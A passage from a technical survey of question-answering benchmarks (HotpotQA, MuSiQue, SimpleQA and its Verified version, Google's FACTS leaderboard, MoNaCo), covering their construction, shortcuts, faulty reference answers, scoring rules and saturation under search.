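The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Weak distractors let a model choose an answer by its type alone. For instance, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a particular nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can ignore the reserve. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, their system still scored 52%.

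By this count, 69% of bridge questions need only one paragraph, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated for all question types. The two groups seem to have applied different standards. A single paragraph may be enough to pick out the right answer without confirming every clue in the question, and a benchmark that scores only the answer gives full credit for that. On most comparison questions, however, the one-paragraph system was close to chance, because one author's birth date doesn't show which of two authors is older.

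Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether models could pick a sentence containing the answer when they scored each sentence without seeing the others. The better model succeeded on 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for a random choice. Shared wording explains some of this. For example, one question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence with the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office". The test is somewhat generous, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model didn't have to choose between them.

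Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine names drawn at random from the documents. A model that saw only the question and the ten options got 68% right. Two models that could also read the documents got 69% and 70%. As Chen and Durrett acknowledge, randomly chosen names are easy to rule out, so this result is better evidence about multiple choice than about HotpotQA in its original form.

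Min and colleagues tested whether better distractors would fix this, using paragraphs that their own system mistook for the source of the answer. The system's score fell from 67% to 47%, but recovered to 60% after they retrained it with distractors of the same kind. When it had to search Wikipedia instead, it scored 39% with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53% when the two gold paragraphs were added. About half of the drop from 67% therefore came from failing to find the right pages, not from having to combine them.

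### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argue in *MuSiQue* that adding more steps doesn't solve the problem. By the earlier formula for how errors add up, a model that gets each step right with probability p has at most a p^k chance of getting all k steps right. If it can guess the last step without doing the earlier ones, it succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as k grows. If p is 90% and r is 70%, a model that works through every step can reach 81% on a two-step question, which is better than guessing, but only 66% on a four-step question, which is worse. A good benchmark needs r to be below p^k.

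They tried to achieve this by building questions from the bottom up:

1. They collected single-step questions, with their answers and paragraphs, from five existing datasets, including Natural Questions.
2. They paired two questions when the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) goes with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
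3. They blanked out the linking name and gave the second question to trained models, along with its paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still answer well, they dropped the pair. They also dropped pairs whose first question the models could answer closed-book.
4. They chained the remaining pairs into questions of two to four steps, which workers rewrote as single questions, though some of these read like riddles. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors were paragraphs that answered other questions in the pool.

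The third step matters most. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed it, which shows how rarely two joined questions depend on each other. The final dataset has about 25,000 questions.

A one-paragraph model similar to the one Min and colleagues used scored 65% on HotpotQA and 32% on MuSiQue. It scored 59% on a version of MuSiQue built without the dependence filter, so the filter accounts for most of the difference, though the comparison is imperfect because a model wrote that version's questions. Trivedi and colleagues also made sure that the training and test questions shared no single-step question, answer or paragraph. This had an even larger effect, since the model scored 85% with an ordinary random split.

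The scores by number of steps fit the argument about shortcuts fairly well. The best system, which worked through the steps one at a time, scored 58% on two-step questions, 48% on three-step questions and 28% on four-step questions. If it had a constant 76% chance of getting each step right, it would score 58%, 44% and 33%. A system that read everything at once and answered directly scored about 42% regardless of the number of steps. We would expect a flat score like this from a model that skips steps, although it doesn't prove that this one did.

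When Trivedi and colleagues reapplied the filter to the finished validation questions, using newly trained models, 21% of the second questions failed. A more lasting weakness is that the filter defines a shortcut by what particular models could do in 2021. A question passed if those models couldn't answer it without its paragraph, but a later model that knows more may answer it easily.

### Use in tests of search agents

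Both sets of 2019 experiments used models that are now obsolete, but research on search agents still commonly uses the two benchmarks. *SEARL* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own tools, describes HotpotQA as a test of complex reasoning across several documents, and MuSiQue as a harder one with fewer shortcuts.

Some researchers also use these benchmarks to develop agents that learn to search by trial and error. Chen, Yan and colleagues (*Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, 2026) reward their agent for overlap between its answer and the reference answer, so an answer gets the same reward whether the agent took a shortcut or used both pages. Their agent scored 58% on HotpotQA and 26% on MuSiQue, compared with 47% and 18% for Search-R1, an agent from 2025. A language model without search scored 18% and 9%.

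Current scores vary widely with the model and the scoring rule. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent with several search tools. Its best exact-match scores were 45.8% on HotpotQA and 29.2% on MuSiQue. The agent's reported score on FRAMES, whose questions need more pages, is about twice its HotpotQA score. This doesn't show that HotpotQA is harder, because exact match rejects many correct answers and Wang and colleagues restricted the agent to a fixed set of Wikipedia articles.

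Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, provide a more useful comparison, because they ran one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with and without documents on 1,000 questions from each benchmark:

| What Gemini 3 Flash had | HotpotQA, exact match | MuSiQue, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question (closed-book) | 39.5% | 17.8% |
| Paragraphs from a single search | 57.2% | 26.6% |
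| The best of three multi-step search systems | 67.8% | 50.5% |

On HotpotQA, the model scored 53% by word overlap without any documents. That is more than half of the best search system's 81%, and well above the 34% that the 2018 system reached by searching Wikipedia. The 81% is close to the 84.5% that people scored when Trivedi and colleagues tested them. Jenkins and colleagues say that HotpotQA is increasingly seen as nearly solved, and they attribute this to both its shortcuts and the amount of Wikipedia that models have memorised.

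Models have more room to improve on MuSiQue, but memory helps there too, and it helps more as models get better. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-5 scored 25% by exact match on MuSiQue closed-book, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 13%. GPT-5 scored 38% by word overlap, above the 32% that the one-paragraph model scored in 2021 when given the documents. GPT-5's search queries often included the name linking two steps before any search had found it. An agent that does this may appear to have followed the whole chain when it only looked up the last link. Models newer than GPT-5 probably remember more.

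Memory can also cause mistakes. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 of their system's wrong answers on MuSiQue and found that it sometimes answered from memory instead of from the text it had read. Six of the 50 questions were themselves faulty because they treated two different things with the same name as one, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan. If those 50 are typical of the system's wrong answers, about 6% of the MuSiQue questions they used have this fault, which is enough to obscure small differences between good systems.

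### Pages used and pages needed

The number of pages used to write a question can differ from the number a model needs to answer it, which depends on the model and on the other pages it can see. HotpotQA questions have two gold paragraphs, but a model needed only one when the distractors were weak, and sometimes needs neither because it remembers the answer. The averages in the earlier comparison of benchmarks count the pages used to write each question, not the pages a model needs. Likewise, N in the formula for how errors add up should be the number of facts the model has to get right.

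Only experiments can show which pages a question needs. A closed-book test shows how many questions need no page at all. Removing the evidence for one step at a time shows whether the model needed that step. *REALHOP* (2026) applied the second test to several multi-hop benchmarks and found that models could still answer correctly after the evidence for a step was removed. It then rebuilt questions from MuSiQue, FRAMES and a long-document benchmark. It rewrote the evidence and added complete rival chains of facts, so that skipping a step should lead to a wrong answer.

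Another option is to give less credit for what a model already knows. Jenkins and colleagues ask the model each question ten times without documents, and weight the question by −log₂ r, where r is the share of correct answers. A question the model gets right half the time has a weight of 1, and one it gets right nine times out of ten has a weight of 0.15. They use these weights to compare the cost of search systems, but the same method would work for accuracy. The drawback is that the weights depend on the model, so scores are comparable only if every system uses the same weights.

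Neither correction accounts for agents that can search the open web, where a page the question's author never saw may already combine the facts. MoNaCo counts 550 pages for its question about the youngest NBA team, but an agent that finds a published ranking of teams by average age needs only one.

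## SimpleQA: single facts that search made easy

HotpotQA and MuSiQue spread the facts needed for each answer over several pages to try to make the questions hard. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, instead has 4,326 questions about single facts, most of them too obscure for the models of the day to remember. Models that answer from memory still get many of them wrong, but by spring 2025 SimpleQA was already too easy for models that can search the web.

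### How OpenAI wrote and graded the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how "AI trainers", people who write and check data for OpenAI, built SimpleQA in two rounds. The first trainer wrote a question with one undisputed answer that would not change over time, and linked to a page that supported it. The trainer then read replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

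One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to specify what kind of answer counts. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would be too ambiguous, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct. The question had to ask for either the city or the company.

Anthropic's models did no better than OpenAI's, which suggests that the questions were hard in general, not only for the OpenAI models used to filter them.

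A model judge compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even in a hedged way, and "not attempted" if it does neither, as when the model admits that it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. These are some of the launch results, all closed-book:

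| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The F-score here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It gives some credit for declining to answer, but it still rewards guessing, as the paper acknowledges. A guess raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. At an F-score of 40%, a guess with a 21% chance of being right is worth making.

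Wei and colleagues suggest instead subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The choice of penalty can change the ranking. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2, so Claude moves ahead.

### Scores with and without search

Closed-book scores have risen a lot. The figures below come from Wei and colleagues; *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025); Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025); Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*; and a table of benchmark leaders on Hugging Face. SimpleQA Verified is a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and when it came out, models had almost the same average score on it as on the original.

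| Date | Questions | Model | Correct, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | SimpleQA | OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% |
| September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% |
| December 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% |
| February 2026 | SimpleQA | ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0% |
| April 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.3% |

Wizwand's page does not label its scores as closed-book, but they are consistent only with that setting. In the April table, each of the top three models led the next by more than four points, so the closed-book test was not saturated.

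Models with search had saturated SimpleQA a year earlier. When OpenAI announced its harder benchmark BrowseComp in 2025, it described SimpleQA as already saturated by models with fast browsing tools, such as GPT-4o with browsing, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). GPT-4o had answered 38% of the questions from memory. Haas and colleagues also report near-perfect results with tools, and conclude that people should use SimpleQA Verified only to measure what a model knows without them.

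Leaderboards don't always separate scores obtained with search from those obtained without it. LLM Stats ranks 44 self-reported SimpleQA scores in one list, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first at 97.1% and an average of 37.8%. Wizwand gives 28.0% for DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking, a closely related model. A difference in knowledge is not a plausible explanation for a 69-point gap, and the higher score was almost certainly obtained with search. A mixed list also makes the saturation index meaningless, since the gap between first and fifth place may only reflect which models could search.

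Closed-book scores are also hard to compare because models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, when asked the questions plainly, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for a wrong guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. It retired its earlier scores, which had measured both knowledge and willingness to guess. A low closed-book score from before the change may therefore reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge. Epoch AI also suspects contamination in one high scorer, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

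### What limits the top of the scale

Recall now seems to be the main limit in the closed-book setting. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by asking it to complete a statement in a context like the one in which the fact originally appeared. They tested recall with differently worded questions that left out that context. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they could reason before answering. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall.

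The original context could also help a model guess a fact it had never stored, so the 95–98% figure may be somewhat too high. Still, if models already store most of the answers they fail to give, closed-book scores can keep rising without larger models.

Once search removes most of this limit, the faulty reference answers begin to matter. Wei and colleagues estimated how many there are by having a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 turned out to be the judge's mistakes and 13 the third trainer's, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month too. The other 28 revealed real faults in the questions, which gives an estimated error rate of around 3%.

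Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between cities was by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The check could not catch a mistake that all three trainers made, for instance because they had read the same incorrect page.

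### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of what they removed was not wrong:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| The source's website restricts use of its content by AI developers | 809 |
| Too many questions with that topic or type of answer | 637 |
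| Ambiguous, or the sources conflict | 145 |
| All three leading models in the filter answered correctly | 73 |

SimpleQA repeated some topics heavily. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that happened to know the subject gained almost three points. Haas and colleagues removed the 809 questions to respect the website owners' wishes, a reason unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

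The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions made up 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage. A 3% error rate would give only about 130 faulty questions in the whole of SimpleQA, and nearly three-quarters of the benchmark had already been removed. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues had favoured those that three leading models all got wrong, which is one reason for the difference. Good models are marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for errors. This can't explain the whole difference unless almost all the faulty questions survived the earlier cuts. Haas and colleagues probably also applied a stricter standard, and 3% may be too low.

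They corrected some answers instead of removing the questions, and changed how the judge treats numbers. The original judge required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The old rule rejected 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still be exact, while medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%.

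Removing the conflicting questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and adding the number ranges raised it to 58.4%. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6%. The averages on the old and new sets are similar because the repairs raised scores by about as much as removing easy questions lowered them.

### What a gap between 95% and 96% can mean

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that 30 of the reference answers (3%) are wrong. One model scores 95% and another 96%, so the judge accepts 950 answers from the first and 960 from the second. What this says about the models depends on how often each of them happened to agree with a wrong reference:

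| Wrong references matched, first and second model | Mistakes on the 970 sound questions, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 and 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 and 20 | 20 | 30 |

In the top row, the second model makes half as many mistakes, a large improvement that looks tiny in the scores. In the middle row the models are equally good, and in the bottom row the model with the lower score is better. We can't tell from the scores alone which row describes the models we are comparing.

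A model can plausibly match a wrong reference answer. A search agent may find the same mistaken page that the trainers used, and a contaminated model may have learned the reference answers. If a question is ambiguous, a model may choose the reading that the trainers had in mind. So 97% is not a strict ceiling. A model that is right about everything scores 97% if it never matches a faulty reference, and somewhat more if it happens to choose the trainers' reading of some ambiguous questions. Once scores reach this range, as DeepSeek's 97.1% does, further gains could come from agreeing with the answer key where it is wrong.

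A one-point gap on 1,000 questions could also easily be noise, since its standard error is about 0.9 points if we treat the two models' results as independent. With all 4,326 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points and the gap becomes statistically significant. But the number of faulty references also grows, to about 130 against a gap of 43 questions. More questions of the same quality would make us surer that the gap is real, but not of which row it belongs to. None of this mattered much when the best models scored around 40%.

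### Separate tests in the FACTS leaderboard

In December 2025, Google introduced a leaderboard that measures factuality with four tests and averages their scores. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, explain that a model can be good at summarising a document and bad at remembering facts, or the reverse. About half of the questions in the three short-answer and image tests are private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, runs all the evaluations. The last column gives the leaders in March 2026 according to the newsletter *The Aggregate Digest*.

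| Test | What the model does | Best at launch | Best in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answers short questions closed-book | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% |
| Search | Answers harder questions with a search tool | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 85.6% |
| Grounding | Writes a long reply using only a supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.2% |
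| Multimodal | Answers questions about an image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | – |

Models released since then probably do better, but the overall average is not a good guide to progress. In March, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the highest average, 67.7%, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored 68.8% at launch. The newer model was ahead on Parametric and Search, so if the scoring had not changed, it must have scored about nine points lower in total on the other two tests.

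The Parametric test is the closest to SimpleQA. Its 2,104 questions reflect what many people ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, but none of five open-weight models (models anyone can download) could answer any question without looking anything up. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers using search and also grades the replies, which might favour Google's models. However, three people checked each answer, and a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking.

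The Search test includes questions that need more than one fact. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*), and another for the sum of three boxers' birth years. All models use the same search engine, so none has the advantage of a better one. On average they ran between three and five searches per question, far fewer than in the benchmarks in the following sections.

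Scoring Parametric and Search separately is worthwhile because models rank so differently on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 models on Parametric and thirteenth on Search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on Parametric and 73% on Search. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap between scores isn't a clean measure of how much search helps, but a ranking by closed-book knowledge is a poor guide to which model to use with a search tool.

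The Grounding scores need more caution than the others. On 320 replies also graded by people, the two model judges' grades matched the human grades 76% and 72% of the time. Labeling every reply as grounded would have matched 79% of the time, without catching a single unsupported claim. A two-point lead on Grounding is therefore little evidence that one model is better than another.

### What a score near the ceiling supports

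A score of 96% on SimpleQA with search supports only the claim that the model will nearly always find and report the answer when a question has one short answer that has not changed since 2023 and appears on more than one website. This ability is useful, and models were less reliable at it a few years ago.

The score measures almost nothing about completeness, because each question has only one item to find. It also measures little of the ability to combine facts, since Haas and colleagues classified only 7% of their questions as needing more than one step, and 4% as needing reasoning such as calculating the difference between two dates. Because errors add up, even very high accuracy on single facts would not by itself carry over to long answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy in short answers correlates with accuracy in long ones.

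SimpleQA also doesn't test whether a model knows when to stop searching, because the model can stop at the first reliable page that gives the answer. Models can judge this badly when questions are just as short but harder to look up. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4 100 questions from SealQA-Hard and tried three commercial search services. The model answered 25 or 26 correctly with each service. It could take up to ten rounds, but averaged fewer than three searches and opened about one page per question. For 67 to 81 of the questions, a model judge found nothing in the search results or opened pages that supported the right answer. More searching might have helped, although some of the failures may have come from poor queries.

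SimpleQA also omits facts that change, in this case deliberately. *Retrieved but Not Read*, a 2026 paper on such facts, found that search raised accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 points over closed-book answers. But when open models answered sports questions from the short previews in search results, 20% of the answers were out of date, compared with only one in 48 when they cited a page they had opened. A model can do very well on SimpleQA without routinely opening the pages it finds.

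### Why such tests are still worth running

Single-fact questions take little compute to ask and are easy to grade, so researchers can run experiments that would be very expensive with long searches. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times and found that the answers the models gave most consistently were more often right, although the models overstated their confidence when asked for it directly. Calderon and Yona collected about 4.5 million responses for their study of recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses closed-book questions to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

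These tests are also one of the clearest ways to measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped three widely used tests from its main index because the best models had largely mastered them, and that one of the replacements measures whether models can recall facts without guessing. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of this kind, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, but came third on the main score, which also accounts for abstention, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

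Epoch AI's prompt gives a fairer comparison of what models know, but because it tells them to guess, the results don't show whether they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Measuring both takes two runs, one with a prompt that encourages guessing and one with a prompt that penalises wrong answers. The second run costs very little because the questions are so short.

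## MoNaCo: how questions needing dozens of documents were written and answered

SimpleQA tests one fact at a time. A question in MoNaCo (short for "More Natural and Complex") can also have a one-word answer, but that answer may depend on hundreds of facts from different Wikipedia pages. Wolfson and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, the Allen Institute for AI, Tel Aviv University and Bar-Ilan University released MoNaCo in August 2025, according to the project's web page, *Reasoning across Dozens of Documents*. They thought it impractical for one person to answer such a question directly, so they split each question into small lookups, paid people to do them, and wrote a program to combine the results.

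### Writing questions for imaginary people

People rarely type questions this large into search engines, and most of their conversations with AI systems are private. Wolfson and colleagues therefore hired 24 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $0.90 per question. Each worker read a short description of one of 28 personas, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, and wrote questions that would interest that person. One worker given a cook persona asked which traditional Bulgarian dishes would suit a girlfriend who is allergic to eggs and dairy.

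The workers also received seven keywords to give them ideas and five time-consuming example questions. The examples came from unrelated personas so that workers couldn't simply paraphrase them. Workers had no templates to fill in and saw no answers or evidence in advance. HotpotQA's workers, by contrast, wrote their questions with the two source paragraphs in front of them.

The workers wrote 1,851 questions, of which 1,315 (71%) passed all the later stages. One author read every question to check that it was grammatical, complex enough and likely to have an answer in Wikipedia. The benchmark therefore leaves out questions that people might well ask but whose answers aren't in Wikipedia.

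### Turning a question into a plan

The method for splitting questions comes from Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*. A question decomposition is a numbered list of steps in ordinary language. Each step performs one operation and can refer to the result of an earlier step by its number. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes:

1. Return Colorado.
2. Return border states of #1.
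3. Return the number of #2.

The 2020 dataset has decompositions for about 84,000 existing questions, and a check found 97.4% of them correct. However, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, it has no reference answers for the individual steps. MoNaCo has these answers, so researchers can see which step a model got wrong.

Four workers who already knew the format wrote MoNaCo's plans at $0.50 per plan. Every lookup in a plan had to be answerable from a single Wikipedia page. The researchers corrected 14% of the plans, mainly because of syntax errors or lookups that Wikipedia couldn't answer.

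A program called the execution engine then works through each plan. It sends lookups to people and runs the other steps as code. If a lookup refers to a list from an earlier step, the engine creates a separate question for each item. In one of the paper's examples, the answers to the first step include Henry IV and Louis XIII, and the engine inserts each king's name into the next step. The published table has 31 operators, made up of the lookup and 30 others for operations such as filtering, sorting, counting, averaging and comparing.

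### One question from start to finish

One MoNaCo question asks whether left-wing parties in European countries are currently more likely than right-wing ones to be led by a woman. Wolfson and colleagues answer it with a 16-step plan that draws on 719 Wikipedia pages. The outline below is reconstructed from the question and the list of operators, so the original steps may differ.

| What happens | Who or what does it |
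|---|---|
| List the countries of Europe | Workers, one question |
| List each country's current political parties | Workers, one question per country |
| Decide whether each party is left-wing, whether it is right-wing, and whether a woman leads it | Workers, three questions per party |
| Pick out the left-wing and right-wing parties, and the ones on each side that women lead | Code |
| Count the parties in these four groups | Code |
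| Calculate the percentage of women leaders on each side and compare the two | Code |

For each lookup, a worker gives the answer and identifies the Wikipedia page, the section, and the sentence or table column that supports it. The worker also sees the original question, which helps when a lookup is ambiguous. If the workers found 150 parties on the left, 45 led by women, and 160 on the right, 32 led by women, the code would calculate shares of 30% and 20%, and the reference answer would be "yes".

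With C countries and P parties in total, this plan produces 1 + C + 3P lookups, or 1,396 for 45 countries with ten parties each. The amount of work depends mostly on the length of the lists and little on the number of steps. For example, finding the Nobel Prize category with the fewest Asian-born recipients takes 6 steps and 871 pages, while a question about the birthplaces of musicians with hit singles takes 22 steps and 449 pages.

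Wolfson and colleagues note that a question can have several valid plans, which differ in how finely they divide the work. Plans can also differ in ways that change the answer. Suppose Europe had only two countries. In the first, women lead both left-wing parties and six of the eight right-wing ones. In the second, women lead two of the eight left-wing parties and neither of the two right-wing ones. The left has the larger share of parties led by women in each country, but if we pool the parties, the right has the larger share, by 60% to 40%. A model that compared the parties country by country would give a defensible answer, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

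### How many documents a typical question needs

Ten workers answered the lookups and were paid $0.20 for each single answer and $0.50 for each list. The benchmark contains 90,773 lookups, of which 40,125 are yes/no questions and 8,549 ask for lists. At these rates, answering every lookup once would cost about $21,000, or $16 per finished question. The evidence comes from 36,194 different Wikipedia pages, and about two-thirds of it is in tables.

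| Per question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 43.3 | 12 |
| Lookups | 66.5 | 23 |
| Answers to lookups | 152.5 | 53 |

The means are about three times the medians because a minority of questions are very large. Half of the questions need 12 pages or fewer, so together they account for at most 14% of the total page count, and the other half must average about 75 pages or more. "Dozens of documents" fairly describes the mean and many of the larger questions, but the typical question needs about one dozen. The 11 examples in the paper's opening table are much larger, with a median of 59 pages.

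The overall score gives every question equal weight, so about half of it comes from questions that need no more than 12 pages. Scores broken down by page count are more informative, because a model could improve its overall score a lot without getting better at the very broad questions for which MoNaCo is best known.

### Comparison with older benchmarks

Wolfson and colleagues compared MoNaCo with eight older benchmarks, using 200 questions from each to study the reasoning involved. Five have come up already: Natural Questions, DROP, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FanOutQA. The other three are *Mintaka* (2022), which has complex questions in several languages, and *QAMPARI* (2022) and QUEST, whose answers are lists.

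| Benchmark | Mean pages | Mean steps | Questions with aggregation | Questions with arithmetic | Different plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 13 |
| DROP | 1.0 | 2.8 | 12.5% | 35.0% | 39 |
| Mintaka | 1.8 | 2.4 | 12.0% | 2.0% | 33 |
| HotpotQA | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 36 |
| MuSiQue | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 30 |
| FanOutQA | 7.0 | 3.2 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 40 |
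| QUEST | 10.5 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22 |
| QAMPARI | 13.0 | 1.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11 |
| MoNaCo | 43.3 | 5.0 | 38.0% | 17.5% | 119 |

Aggregation here means an operation such as a sum, an average or a maximum. Two questions have the same plan if they use the same operations in the same order. Because a few plans may cover most of a benchmark, Wolfson and colleagues also calculated Shannon's diversity index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of questions that use plan i. The value e^H is the number of equally common plans that would be just as diverse. By this measure, MoNaCo has about 88 plans, DROP has 18 and QAMPARI has 4.

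MoNaCo's questions need the most pages on average, though their median of 12 is close to the means for QUEST and QAMPARI. The figures for steps and plans are less comparable because people wrote MoNaCo's plans, while GPT-4o wrote the plans for the other eight benchmarks. Some of the difference may come from how finely each split up the questions.

The columns measure different kinds of difficulty. DROP questions, for example, need arithmetic twice as often as MoNaCo questions, but all the evidence for each DROP question is on one page.

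### Checking single facts

To check a worker's answer to a lookup with a single answer, Wolfson and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same question, then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, another worker answered, and this continued until two answers matched. The standard for a match was fairly strict. One example in the instructions to GPT-4o treats "23 years" and the start and end dates of a 23-year reign as different answers. This strictness mostly costs money, because it sends correct answers back for another check.

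For yes/no lookups, the procedure amounts to a majority vote between two workers and GPT-4o. Suppose that workers are wrong 5% of the time, GPT-4o is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is then wrong about 1.2% of the time, much less often than a single worker. But a question with 23 such lookups would still have about a one in four chance of containing at least one wrong answer. The final answer may still be right, for example if one misclassified party barely changes a percentage. The vote would be wrong more often if workers and GPT-4o tended to make the same mistakes.

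The authors also read 2,079 of the lookup tasks to give the workers feedback and validated the final answer to every question. Workers marked 5,363 lookups as impossible to answer from Wikipedia. After a second attempt at those with weak or missing explanations, 4,083 remained, or 4.5% of the total.

### Lists that keep only what two people found

GPT-4o was not reliable enough to check lists, so at least two workers answered each list question. Wolfson and colleagues accepted a pair of lists if it passed two tests:

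- The number of shared items, divided by the length of the longer list, was above 0.77.
- The difference in length, divided by the length of the longer list, was below 0.25.

If the lists failed either test, more workers answered the question until two lists passed. The reference list included only the items that both workers gave.

Suppose one worker lists 20 items and another lists 18, with 16 on both lists. The overlap is 16/20, or 0.80, and the difference in length is 2/20, or 0.10, so the pair passes and the 16 shared items become the reference list. If the other six items, four from the first worker and two from the second, are all mistakes, they should be left out. But if all 22 items are correct, a model that lists them all gets a precision of 73% and an F1 of 84%, while a model that lists only the 16 shared items gets 100% on both.

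If every item on either worker's list is correct, a model that gives all of them gets the same F1 as one worker's list scored against the other's. That F1 is about 77% for a pair of lists that barely passes. A model that also gave correct items both workers missed would score even lower.

Many of these lists are intermediate results, where a missing item can do more damage. If the list of a country's parties omits one, the engine never creates questions about that party, and later checks on the lookups won't reveal the omission. If the original question asks for a count, the reference answer will be too low.

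The workers' pay may have made omissions more likely. They earned $0.50 per list, and although the median list has 5 items, 155 lists have more than 100 and 18 have more than 500. The length check would catch one worker who stopped early, but not two who stopped at about the same point.

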